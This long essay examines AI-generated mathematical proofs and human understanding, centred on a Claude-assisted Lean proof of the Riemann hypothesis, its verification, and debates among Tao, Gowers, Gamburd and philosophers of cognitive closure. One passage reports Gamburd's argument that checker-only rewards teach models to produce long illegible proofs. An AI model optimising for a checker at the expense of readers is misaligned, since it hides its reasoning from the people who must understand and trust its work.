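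Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, worries that physicists will soon have computer solutions they cannot understand. He finds this unacceptable because he thinks the whole aim of physics is to understand everything from first principles. Newsroom America reports that he calls this prospect the "dystopia of future science".

AI has become good at physics. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and a colleague collected unpublished problems that take leading physicists about a day each. In preliminary results from September 2026, leading models solved about 60 per cent of them. By the time the full set was ready, GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90 per cent, according to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026). This makes Krenn's prediction more urgent but does not confirm it, because physicists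 had already solved these problems, so people could understand the answers.

Krenn doesn't think the situation he fears would have to be permanent. He expects that tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break a baffling solution into pieces physicists can manage. So although he speaks of solutions that physicists "cannot" understand, he is worried about a limit of present methods. But as with neurons, understanding each piece may not be enough to understand the whole.

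Asimov Press is more pessimistic and suggests that AI may not be able to make real breakthroughs without some loss of legibility. An AI scientist would have no reason to use human concepts, just as a chess program has no reason to explain its moves. That is a good reason to expect AI discoveries to be hard to understand at first. But AlphaZero had no reason to use human concepts either, and Schut and colleagues still seem to have taught some of its ideas to people. Doing so took researchers who were looking for teachable ideas, access to the network's internals, and four grandmasters willing to study the results. If laboratories fund new discoveries but not that kind of work, scientists may fail to understand discoveries that they could have learned.

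## The machine-made proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Krenn feared that scientists would soon have computer solutions they could not understand. Something close to this happened on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude. Other people confirmed by computer within a day that the proof is correct, but nobody, including Alpöge, fully understands it yet.

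### What the hypothesis claims

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, are whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. They become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a number t, roughly one number in every ln t is prime (ln is the natural logarithm), so near a trillion about one in 28 is. A standard formula adds up these proportions to estimate how many primes lie below any number. Below a trillion, it gives about 37.6 billion and is off by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026).

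Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 limits how far off the formula can be. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number s above 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part and so correspond to points on a plane. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the "trivial" zeros, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann's hypothesis is that these other points all have a real part of exactly ½, so they lie on one straight line.

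Each of those other zeros adds a wave to the formula's error, and the zero's real part determines how fast the wave grows. When the numbers get 100 times larger, the wave gets about 10 times larger if the real part is ½, but would get about 63 times larger if it were 0.9. The hypothesis rules out the faster-growing waves and implies that, for all but small x, the error below x is less than √x × ln x ÷ 8π. When x is a trillion, this limit is about 1.1 million.

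Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, so they wanted more from a proof than confirmation. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize the problem partly because they expect a solution to need new mathematics or a new connection between two areas. A proof that nobody understands does not yet give mathematicians either of these.

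### What Alpöge released

Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in 175,187 files, rather than an ordinary paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs so that a computer can check every step. Understanding AI estimates that this release is longer than all the Lean code humans have ever written.

According to the note, which thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the argument descends from one by Sergei Stepanov. In 1969 Stepanov gave a new proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. He needed to show that there were few points of a certain kind, so he built a polynomial that is zero many times over at each one, just as (x − 2)³ is zero three times over at 2. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000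 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero 20 times over at each point, there can be at most 50 points.

Mathematicians create and detect repeated zeros of a polynomial by differentiating it. Nobody knew how to do anything similar with whole numbers. Alpöge's substitute is a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift takes the place of one repeat of a zero. Claude suggested the length of the chain, which is √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X. For the primes up to a trillion, the chain has a million lifts.

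Alpöge can therefore state a central idea in a few sentences, and another number theorist can at least see what it is for. Alpöge understands the details less well, and he admitted in a footnote that he had yet to master what Claude contributed. He relied on an AI-generated summary to describe those parts and warned that his description "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

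### What Lean checks

Mathematicians writing an ordinary proof leave out steps that they expect an expert to fill in. A proof in Lean must include all of them. If a proof uses the fact that every prime above 2 is odd to conclude that 7 is odd, the file must also contain a proof that 7 is prime. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules.

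The kernel checks proofs the same way whoever wrote them, so nobody has to trust Claude. But Lean has had bugs, so programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages. Two versions are unlikely to contain the same bug, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

People have to check the definitions, because no kernel can check whether the theorem in a file is the one they care about. Suppose the author had mistakenly defined "non-trivial zero" so that no number qualified. The statement that all such zeros lie on the line would then be true, easy to prove and worthless, and the kernel would accept the proof.

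On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified both the statement and the proof. Two organisations that support this work, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, endorsed their announcement. The communities had confirmed four things:

1. The statement is the real one. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
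2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and produced identical copies of the proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, and two independent tools found that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis was also older than the proof, so nobody could have worded it to suit Alpöge's argument. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* had already described it in 2025. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is sound, according to the full text of the announcement in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026).

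Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of the checks. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), he confirmed that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so Alpöge and Claude had not added an assumption. The theorems include a generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that mathematicians use to count, for instance, the primes ending in 7. They do not cover wider families of L-functions. Alpöge expects to extend the proof to some of those families but has not published an extension.

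The communities listed Lean's official kernel among the programs that had accepted the exported proof, but a day later the log showed a repeat of that check still running, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com. The completed checks had found no errors. For the proof to be wrong, all of those programs would need to have unnoticed bugs. One critic claimed on the first day to have found a fatal flaw, but Singal, in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, reported on 2 December that experts thought the proof had held up.

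By early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. No journal had published a readable account of the whole proof, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human fully understood it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

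### Why it is so long

There is no reliable page count for the proof. Alpöge first said that he had tried to produce a readable version and reached more than 250,000 pages, but three days later he called this a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家澄清 Claude 证明黎曼猜想争议*, which summarises the same post, says that the 60,000 pages were also a joke, and about a different problem.

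The proof does run to 17 million lines, but that count doesn't measure how much mathematics it needs. Alpöge admitted that the Lean was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", as Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reported. He said he should have cleaned it up first, but that this was harder than he expected and much of the material would probably turn out to be unnecessary. Some padding is normal in machine-written Lean. Anthropic reported that another large proof by Claude ran to 13 million lines, of which about 2.5 million were automatically generated boilerplate.

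This part of the length is a social limit. Alpöge could have spent another few months tidying the code, but he felt he could not bear to wait longer to publish. Other people can now tidy it for him, and they have started to make guides to it. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, by pengowray, maps all 175,187 files and measures how much each repeats the one before. The map also uses another volunteer's attempt to match the steps Alpöge describes to places in the code. Some matches are clear, but others rest on weak evidence. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, had released a draft explanation of the methods by 22 November.

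The proof may still be very long after tidying. Alpöge thinks this is because mathematicians lack a definition. In Stepanov's simpler setting, an object called H¹ organises the argument, but nobody has found its counterpart for ordinary numbers. He has always thought that the hypothesis should have a fairly simple proof, and he takes the difficulty of this one as a sign that the existing framework is incomplete. If he is right, the remaining length is due to the limits of present methods, much as nobody before Newton could explain why the planets move in ellipses.

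A much shorter proof may already exist. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 940-page draft without AI, and the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced it hours after Alpöge's release. In late November, other mathematicians were still working through it, and thezvi reported that Masullo said it was far from ready and had a number of problems. If the draft is right, people can prove the hypothesis in under a thousand pages. Its failure would be only weak evidence that a proof must be longer. Logicians have shown that some theorems have only enormously long proofs, but nobody has shown that the Riemann hypothesis is one of them.

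### A 166-page proof and a telephone call

An earlier machine-made proof gives a better idea of how many lines of Lean correspond to a page. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a flowing fluid can break down. It published a 166-page paper and 616,000 lines of Lean, or about 3,700 lines per page. At that rate, Alpöge's 17 million lines would correspond to a paper of about 4,600 pages. This is only a rough guide, because the two proofs may contain very different amounts of padding.

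Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted related results he had reached with Alpöge. The pair built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started, and they too used Lean to check their work, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Explaining this human-led argument to Tao over the telephone took half an hour.

The two are not strictly comparable. Buckmaster and Alpöge did not prove the same thing as OpenAI, and half an hour was enough to convey the main idea but not to check every estimate. Tao is also an exceptional listener who knows these equations well. OpenAI's proof may contain an idea that could be explained just as quickly once someone found it. But the call shows that a proof's length is a poor guide to how long it takes to understand. Buckmaster and Alpöge knew which steps were essential and which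 were routine. No one can tell a reader of the 17 million lines of Lean which steps are which, because even Alpöge does not fully know.

### Thirty years of reading

Although the figure of 60,000 pages is doubtful, it is useful for seeing what sort of obstacle length is. At one page an hour, a reader would need 60,000 hours. If she works 2,000 hours a year, that is 30 years, or most of a career. Thirty readers could finish in one year. The same arithmetic gives very different results for the other lengths:

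| Text | Pages | Years for one reader |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper | 166 | 0.08 (about a month) |
| Masullo's draft | 940 | 0.5 |
| Riemann proof, at OpenAI's lines per page | 4,600 | 2.3 |
| Riemann proof, at the disputed page count | 60,000 | 30 |
| The Lean code itself, printed at 50 lines a page | 340,000 | 170 |

Nobody lives long enough to read the last of these, but 170 people could read it in a year. On the common-sense interpretation of Humphreys's definition, the code may be essentially opaque to any one mathematician but not to a profession of many thousands. Whether 30 or 170 people ever do the reading depends on whether someone pays them and whether universities give them credit.

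The calculation is rough because it allows an hour for every page. A page of unfamiliar mathematics may take far longer, and one that repeats the previous page may take far less. Readers can also skip unnecessary pages. If nine-tenths of the 60,000 pages are padding, one reader needs three years rather than thirty, though someone must first work out which pages to skip.

Dividing the work is easier in Lean than in an ordinary manuscript. Each file lists the earlier files it relies on, so a reader can start in the middle and take the earlier theorems as given. But after a year, none of the thirty readers would know why the hypothesis is true, because each would know only 2,000 pages of the proof. They would have to explain their parts to one another, and thirty people make 435 pairs. Then they would have to do what mathematicians call digestion, which is turning a correct proof into something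 their colleagues can teach and reuse.

Reading every line may also be the wrong approach, as it was with Weinberg's glass of water. Someone who finds the missing definition could explain the proof in a semester of lectures without having read most of the code.

### How machines write proofs

Part of the difficulty may come from how AI systems write proofs, whatever their length. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, using Euclid's *Elements*, the Greek textbook that builds geometry and number theory from a few definitions and postulates. They had Claude Opus 4.6 prove all 465 propositions three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proof, the models could use only the definitions, postulates and propositions that came earlier in the book. They were not shown Euclid's proofs, although all three had probably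 been trained on them.

The researchers then compared each proof's citations with those in Thomas Heath's standard English translation. They scored each pair of proofs by dividing the number of citations they share by the number of different citations across both. If Euclid cites propositions 4, 5 and 8, and a model cites propositions 4 and 5 and two definitions, they share two of five citations, a score of 0.4. Opus's three runs averaged about 0.68 against one another but only about 0.37 against Heath.

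About 40 per cent of the models' citations were to definitions, postulates and other foundations, compared with 13 per cent in Heath. A model often rebuilds an argument from more basic parts instead of citing an existing theorem that would suffice, which Li and colleagues call "building from the ground up". The models' proofs were also longer, averaging 568 words for Opus, 702 for Fable and 375 for Astra, compared with 314 in Heath.

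Most proofs still followed Euclid's path in finer or coarser steps, but Opus took a different route in about 27 per cent of cases. It did so more often on harder propositions: the share was 10 per cent for those with the shortest human proofs and 69 per cent for those with the longest. This suggests the difference could be even larger in research mathematics, though nobody has measured it there.

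Some of the difference may come from the study's design. The models had to list everything they used, while Euclid often relied on definitions and postulates without citing them. Many of the 132 definitions in the *Elements* are never cited in its proofs. The study also compares the models with only one human text. Two mathematicians working separately might also share only 37 per cent of their citations, and three attempts by the same mathematician might be as alike as Opus's were. Li and colleagues counted citations but did not ask anyone to read the proofs. A beginner might find a proof from first principles easier to follow because it requires knowing fewer theorems.

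An expert, however, uses named theorems to keep track of a long argument. When she recognises a step, she can take it in at once and move on, but if a model has rebuilt that step from smaller ones, she has to work out that it is the same step. A library of 17 million lines written this way would be hard to follow even if each line were clear.

Rewording the prompts did not remove the style, so asking a model to write like a human may not be enough. But the style varies between models. Fable took a different route from Euclid in 7 per cent of cases and Astra in 35 per cent. Developers might therefore be able to address this part of the problem through design, by training models to cite familiar theorems, much as OpenAI's researchers trained theirs to write solutions that a weaker model could check.

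### Whether an unintelligible proof is a proof

Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said that a mathematician who has followed every line of a paper should end up with a deep understanding of why the result is true, and that this is missing when a computer does the checking. He expects Alpöge's proof to satisfy him eventually, but in the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, he asked himself whether he understood it and answered "Not yet".

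The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede make the stronger claim that an unintelligible proof is not a proof. On this view, the Riemann hypothesis may still be unproved, even though every checker has accepted the code. The view fits what many mathematicians say they want. Li and colleagues report that 25 Fields medalists signed an open letter in September 2026 calling problem-solving only a means to "conceptual understanding and insight".

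One reply is that intelligibility depends on the reader and the date. If a team published a clear explanation of Alpöge's code in 2029, it would be odd for the code to become a proof that year without any change to it. A defender could answer that the explanation is the first proof, and that mathematicians had only excellent evidence until then. That is consistent, but "evidence" is a weak word for what they have. Calculating zeros one at a time gives only evidence, because a later zero could be an exception, whereas a correct formal derivation rules out all exceptions.

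Mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming that the hypothesis is true, and they can now drop that assumption without understanding any of the code. Other benefits depend on people understanding the proof, so a checker can't supply them. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said that a proof that was both correct and understood would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics that are so far only partly connected.

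It therefore seems better to say that Alpöge and Claude have proved the hypothesis and that nobody has yet explained the proof. De Toffoli and Duede's standard may still be a good way to decide who gets credit. If journals and prize committees required an intelligible account, authors would have a reason to write one before announcing a result. But "unintelligible" would then have to mean that nobody has made the proof intelligible so far, and nobody has given evidence that this proof must stay unintelligible.

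## How mathematicians come to understand a proof, and how that can stop

Programs checked Alpöge's proof within a day, but people may need years to understand it. Someone has to find the ideas in the code, explain them to colleagues and teach them to students. If mathematicians can do this but nobody pays or credits them for it, the proof will stay opaque for purely social reasons.

Mathematicians have to digest the proofs that machines produce, and Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, thinks the real danger is that "the social structures that currently support this digestion process will be destroyed". He does not fear that mathematicians will be unable to digest the proofs. He wrote this on 17 September 2026, nine days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, in a post quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026). He finds machine-made proofs badly written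 but not totally opaque, as some people had expected them to be, and thinks the bad writing is almost certainly temporary.

Gowers wrote this two months before Alpöge released a far longer proof, so he may have been too optimistic about how readable such proofs would be. But his fear applies even to well-written proofs, because readers still need years of study to understand them.

### If every mathematician died

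In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* (July 2026), Gowers asked readers to imagine a pandemic that kills every mathematician and nobody else. All the books and papers survive, but he thinks nobody would have any idea what to do with them, and that reviving the subject would take decades.

Physicists and engineers would still know a good deal of mathematics, and textbooks would take them further. Research papers would be much harder to follow, because mathematicians write them for a few specialists who already know why a question matters, which older papers to trust, and which steps are routine. If Gowers is right, mathematicians keep much of their understanding in their heads and pass it on in person. The theorems would be as certain as before, and anyone could still use Lean to check a proof file.

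"Decades" is a guess, but even a much longer delay would not make this a fixed limit. The survivors would have the same kind of minds as the people who died, and Gowers expects they could eventually rebuild what was lost.

He then replaces the pandemic in the story with AI that is so good at mathematics that people no longer spend years becoming experts. After a decade or two, the literature is far larger and no community understands it. Almost all of mathematics would be like the areas that survive today only in old papers that nobody reads.

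These two disasters would need different remedies. After the pandemic, many people would want to learn but nobody could teach them, so a good AI tutor might save them decades. In the other scenario, people would already have the tutor, but too few would want to learn. Gowers expects AI systems to become much better at explaining proofs, and asks why a future version of ChatGPT could not write the ideal textbook for each reader. A curious person could then learn whatever she liked, but if everyone studied different things alone, mathematics would no longer be something people do together.

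The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which has more than 3,000 signatories, warns that automation may cause broader understanding of the field to be "permanently lost". Gowers attended the workshop that led to the declaration but did not sign it, because he was unsure of some of its claims. Even a permanent loss could be social. If no university ever again trained people to read research mathematics, nobody would understand it, although they could have learned to.

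Something similar has happened on a small scale without AI. In the 1970s William Thurston proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, he recalled that other mathematicians soon began leaving the subject and advising students against it because they thought he was finishing it off, though he believed plenty remained to be done. He concluded that people had wanted understanding from him more than answers. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching his way of thinking, and the area then attracted many people. One case proves little, but it shows that a fast supply of correct theorems can drive people away from a subject, and that the person supplying them can help prevent this.

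### From a correct proof to a textbook

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, divides the work on a problem into five stages. He starts from the simple goal of solving as many unsolved problems as possible and adds whatever turns out to be missing.

1. **Generation.** Someone finds a proof.
2. **Verification.** Someone confirms that it is correct. Mathematicians with public email addresses already receive a steady stream of wrong proofs of the Riemann hypothesis.
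3. **Exposition.** Someone writes the proof so that other mathematicians can follow it.
4. **Digestion.** Other mathematicians work through it, accept it and use it in their own research.
5. **Canonicalization.** The result enters the textbooks, restated in its natural generality and with the right proof, which may not be the first one.

Alpöge's proof has passed the first two stages, and volunteers have begun the third.

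Tao thinks a proof can be written so smoothly that it becomes harder to digest. Human authors often leave signs of the steps they struggled with, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. If an AI system polishes everything equally, the reader cannot tell the hard steps from the routine ones. Tao's example is a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, which he covered in frustrated notes as a young man. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and he later sought them out.

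This means that a company could train a model to write proofs that readers rate as clear but that don't help them much. Authors should still write well, because bad writing can make a proof harder to read without teaching anyone anything. Current AI systems often write this way, spending pages on trivial steps and hurrying through the new ones.

AI systems speed up generation and verification far more than the later stages. Suppose machines produce 1,000 correct proofs a year in a field whose members can digest 50. After ten years, its members will have digested 500 and 9,500 will be waiting. Tao calls this "proof abundance" and points out that journals, prizes and hiring rules date from a time when proofs were scarce.

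There are early signs that this process is stopping. A website that collects problems posed by Paul Erdős has received dozens of AI-generated proofs. In many cases no expert has volunteered to check them, and some submitters say they are not qualified to do so. In a controlled test called First Proof, four AI systems tried ten unpublished research problems, and referees passed at least one solution to seven of the ten. Running the systems cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem, which would not pay for much of an expert's time.

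Mathematicians facing a backlog of proofs could choose the 50 most interesting and ignore the rest, so a backlog doesn't limit what they can understand. They can also use AI to read faster. Nine days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol released a paper about the construction. Gamburd reports that they used Claude and ChatGPT mostly to decipher what OpenAI's paper stated, and that two colleagues then compared the results with the Lean code. They did not claim to have checked the whole argument. They got this far quickly because they already knew the equations well enough to ask useful questions. Gowers thinks people may stop acquiring that knowledge.

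### Giving credit for explaining

Tao wants mathematicians to care less about who solves a problem first and more about who explains, referees and rewrites the solution. Borrowing from Thurston's essay, he judges success by whether mathematicians' work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math". He also suggests that if authors cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on their result, they should not publish it, and mathematicians should regard the proof as incomplete even if a computer has verified it.

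Gowers makes a similar proposal about credit. Suppose one person gets an AI system to solve an important problem with a single prompt, and another works out what the solution means and explains it to everyone else. He thinks the second person should get most of the credit. This credit would be more like the gratitude people feel towards the author of a beautiful textbook than admiration for a brilliant solver.

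One recent case suggests that this work deserves the credit. In spring 2026 Liam Price used an AI model to solve problem 1196 on the Erdős list. Nat Sothanaphan and Jared Lichtman made the solution readable, and a group of eight then expanded it into a paper. According to Gamburd, the key idea also gave a cleaner proof of another of Erdős's conjectures. The group might not have noticed this if everyone had stopped once the original solution was known to be correct.

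A hiring committee would find such work harder to measure. The economist Robin Hanson proposed paying and promoting people who fill important gaps in mathematical understanding, even where an AI has already proved the theorems. He withdrew the idea within hours. He noted that mathematicians have had a lot of practice agreeing on whether a proof is correct, but have few ways of agreeing on who has improved their understanding.

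This is a serious difficulty, though perhaps not as bad as Hanson thought. Committees already judge textbooks, lectures and survey articles, if not very consistently. They could also look at what happens afterwards. If other mathematicians use an explanation to prove something new, or students learn in a month what used to take a year, the explanation has worked. Unfortunately, young mathematicians need jobs before that evidence is available.

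### A proof that no one person has read

Mathematicians faced a version of this problem long before AI could prove anything. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations and reflections of a square. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are of whole numbers. The classification theorem lists them all, in 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions.

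Its proof takes up about 10,000 journal pages by about a hundred authors. At one page an hour, the rate used for the Riemann proof, a reader could finish in five years, but Gamburd says that no one person has read it all. In 1994 the topologist Morris Hirsch asked whether any expert claimed to have done so.

The leaders of the project to classify the finite simple groups announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but one large part existed only as an unfinished manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a replacement for that part in 2004, in more than 1,200 pages.

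Gamburd argues that the community understands the classification even if no individual does, because every part has someone who understands it. But these experts were getting older, and few young mathematicians were learning the methods, since the problem was supposedly solved. Some of the experts set out to write a second, more unified version of the proof before they retired. Daniel Gorenstein, who had led the original effort, worked on it with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume appeared, and mathematicians have now been rewriting the proof for about thirty years.

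This is a slow version of Gowers's pandemic. The hurry to rewrite the 10,000 pages while the experts were alive supports his claim that papers alone are not enough. It also shows that digesting a proof can be slow even when its authors are human and knew why they took each step.

Anyone who tries to understand Alpöge's proof will find it harder to get started, because no author ever understood large parts of it. They can ask Claude to explain a passage, but they will have to check the explanation themselves. They do know, though, that the proof has no gap like the one Aschbacher and Smith had to fill.

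### A claimed proof that divides its readers

The dispute over the abc conjecture, in which mathematicians disagree about whether there is a proof to understand, shows that advantage clearly. The conjecture is about whole numbers a and b with no common factor, and their sum c. It compares c with the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 4 + 5 = 9, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30, much more than 9. For 5 + 27 = 32, the product is also 30, but c is larger. The conjecture puts a limit on such exceptions. For any fixed power above 1, even 1.001, c is larger than the product raised to that power in only finitely many cases.

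In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, about 500 pages long. It relied on a theory he had developed largely alone, with its own vocabulary. Two German mathematicians, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, visited him in 2018 to discuss the proof and afterwards reported that an essential step did not follow. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory. A journal run by his own institute published the papers in 2021, but the disagreement continued. Gamburd reports that in September 2026 fifteen mathematicians at Caltech named the abc conjecture among problems whose "proofs—or claimed proofs" many of their colleagues find difficult to understand or unsatisfying.

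This is not evidence that some proofs are beyond most people. If Scholze and Stix are right, readers have failed to understand why the step follows because it does not follow. If Mochizuki is right, he and his colleagues have failed to explain the step to people who can follow difficult mathematics, and a better explanation could end the dispute.

Lean is well suited to a disagreement of this kind. If someone wrote the disputed step in Lean, both sides accepted the definitions, and Lean's kernel verified the proof, the objection would fail. Repeated failed attempts would count against Mochizuki, but less decisively, because the people trying might have misunderstood him.

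The dispute also shows what happens when Tao's second stage fails. Few mathematicians will spend years digesting a theory that may contain a fatal error, so nobody writes the textbooks that would let others judge it. Mochizuki says he understands his proof, but he cannot get others to agree that it is correct. Everyone can confirm that Alpöge's proof is correct, though nobody fully understands it. Alpöge's seems the better place to start, because people who study it will not be wasting their time on a false proof.

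### Proofs too long for a lifetime

In September 2026, Alexander Gamburd, a mathematician at the City University of New York, predicted that AI systems would soon write proofs too intricate and too long "for any human mind to fathom in a single human life". He accepted that people could presumably read OpenAI's 166 pages on Navier–Stokes, even if nobody had yet said publicly that they had read them all.

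Gamburd's reason is how companies train these systems. Suppose a model can prove a theorem either in ten pages that make the idea clear or in a million lines that don't. The proof checker Lean accepts both, so both earn the same reward. In Gamburd's words, "the reader's verdict is not a reward at all". If the long proof is easier to find, the model will learn to write proofs like it. Companies like this kind of reward because running Lean costs almost nothing, while expert readers are slow and expensive.

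This is a good reason to expect illegible proofs, but it is a social one, because companies choose what to reward. OpenAI's experiment with grade-school problems showed that they can reward legibility too. Gamburd has therefore predicted what will happen if companies keep training their models as they do now, but he has not shown that the theorems have no readable proofs.

His standard of a single human life also matters less than it seems, because mathematicians can divide a long proof among themselves, as they did with the classification of finite simple groups.

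Some proofs are too long for people to read, even if many share the work. In 2016 Heule, Kullmann and Marek proved that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can each be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. They also proved that this is impossible if 7,825 is included. Their computer proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. At 2,000 characters a page, that is about 100 billion pages, which would take one reader 50 million years of work, or 100,000 readers 500 years.

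The three researchers had that program split the problem into an enormous number of cases because they knew no better argument. Nobody had trained it to produce proofs that pass a checker, so rewards cannot be the only cause of unreadable proofs, and changing them would not have made this one readable. Mathematicians may yet find a short reason why the colouring fails, so the most anyone has shown is a limit of present methods. But there may be no such reason, and in that case rewarding legibility would not produce one.

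Gamburd wants mathematicians to respond by refusing to accept a theorem until a person understands the proof and can explain it. Journals have done something similar before. The *Annals of Mathematics* adopted a policy on computer-assisted proofs when it considered Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. Under the policy, referees must check the human part of a proof in the usual way, and an interested reader must be able to confirm that the code works as claimed.

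Such rules would give companies that want recognition from mathematicians a reason to produce readable proofs. They would influence a company that only wants to use the theorem less, because it can rely on Lean to check the proof and doesn't need a journal's approval.

Companies that want to reward legibility will need people who can recognise it. Many people can judge a solution to a grade-school problem, but only a few specialists could say whether a proof in research mathematics had taught them anything. If universities stop training such specialists, companies may no longer be able to tell whether a proof is legible.

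## Whether the human mind has fixed limits

Nobody has shown that any of the networks or proofs described so far must stay beyond human understanding. Some philosophers still think that the human mind, by its nature, must have fixed limits. They defend cognitive closure, the thesis that there are truths people cannot grasp. The philosopher Owen Flanagan named them "the new mysterians". Most of them were writing about consciousness or science in general, not AI.

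### From evolved brains to closed questions

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides open questions into problems, which people could solve even if they haven't yet, and mysteries, which they never could. He considers it a truism that a biological creature faces mysteries. The argument for this has three steps:

1. The human mind is an evolved organ with a particular structure.
2. Every other animal has a mind whose structure puts some truths out of its reach. A dog will never understand prime numbers.
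3. So the structure of the human mind puts some truths out of our reach too.

In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) set out several versions of this argument before arguing against it. The psychologist Steven Pinker adds that our ancestors could have children without understanding the universe, so it would have been wasteful to evolve brains that could understand it. Chomsky argues that limits come with abilities. In his view, the inborn structure that lets a child learn a language so quickly also restricts what she can learn, and a mind without any structure could achieve nothing.

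The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, used the term *epistemic boundedness* for the idea that the mind's structure constrains which problems people can solve, and therefore what they can know. He reasoned that any finite thinking system has some structure, which restricts the thoughts it can have, so he would expect a designed mind to have such limits as well as an evolved one.

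Step 3 is the weakest. The first two steps are hard to deny, but a mind's structure can limit it without putting any truth out of its reach. Fodor himself discusses the psychologist George Miller's finding that people who hear a list of unrelated items once can repeat only about seven. That limit probably comes from the mind's structure, but anyone can get around it by writing the list down. A defender of closure has to show that some limits have no such workaround. Other animals provide little evidence either way, because none of them can write or do mathematics. Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, calls the conclusion unwarranted because it remains unclear how our genes constrain scientific theories at all.

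Even if the argument works, we can't use it to identify which truths are closed. In Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?*, the astrophysicist Martin Rees says that there might be concepts crucial to physics that we are no more aware of than a monkey is of Darwinism. He may be right, but a physicist with a baffling question can't learn from this whether her question is a mystery or a problem she should keep working on.

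### McGinn on consciousness

Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), claims that how the brain produces consciousness is a mystery. He calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if the mind's ways of forming concepts do not allow it to grasp that property or theory.

To illustrate, he imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It might watch water boil and wonder why, but it could never conceive of atoms. It would stay puzzled for ever by something that has an ordinary explanation. McGinn thinks that people are in this position with consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains it, but he argues that we can't form a concept of that property in any of the ways open to us:

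- **Introspection** shows people their experiences, but not how those experiences depend on the brain.
- **Observing the brain** reveals only things laid out in space, and nobody can imagine a spatial property that would make consciousness intelligible.
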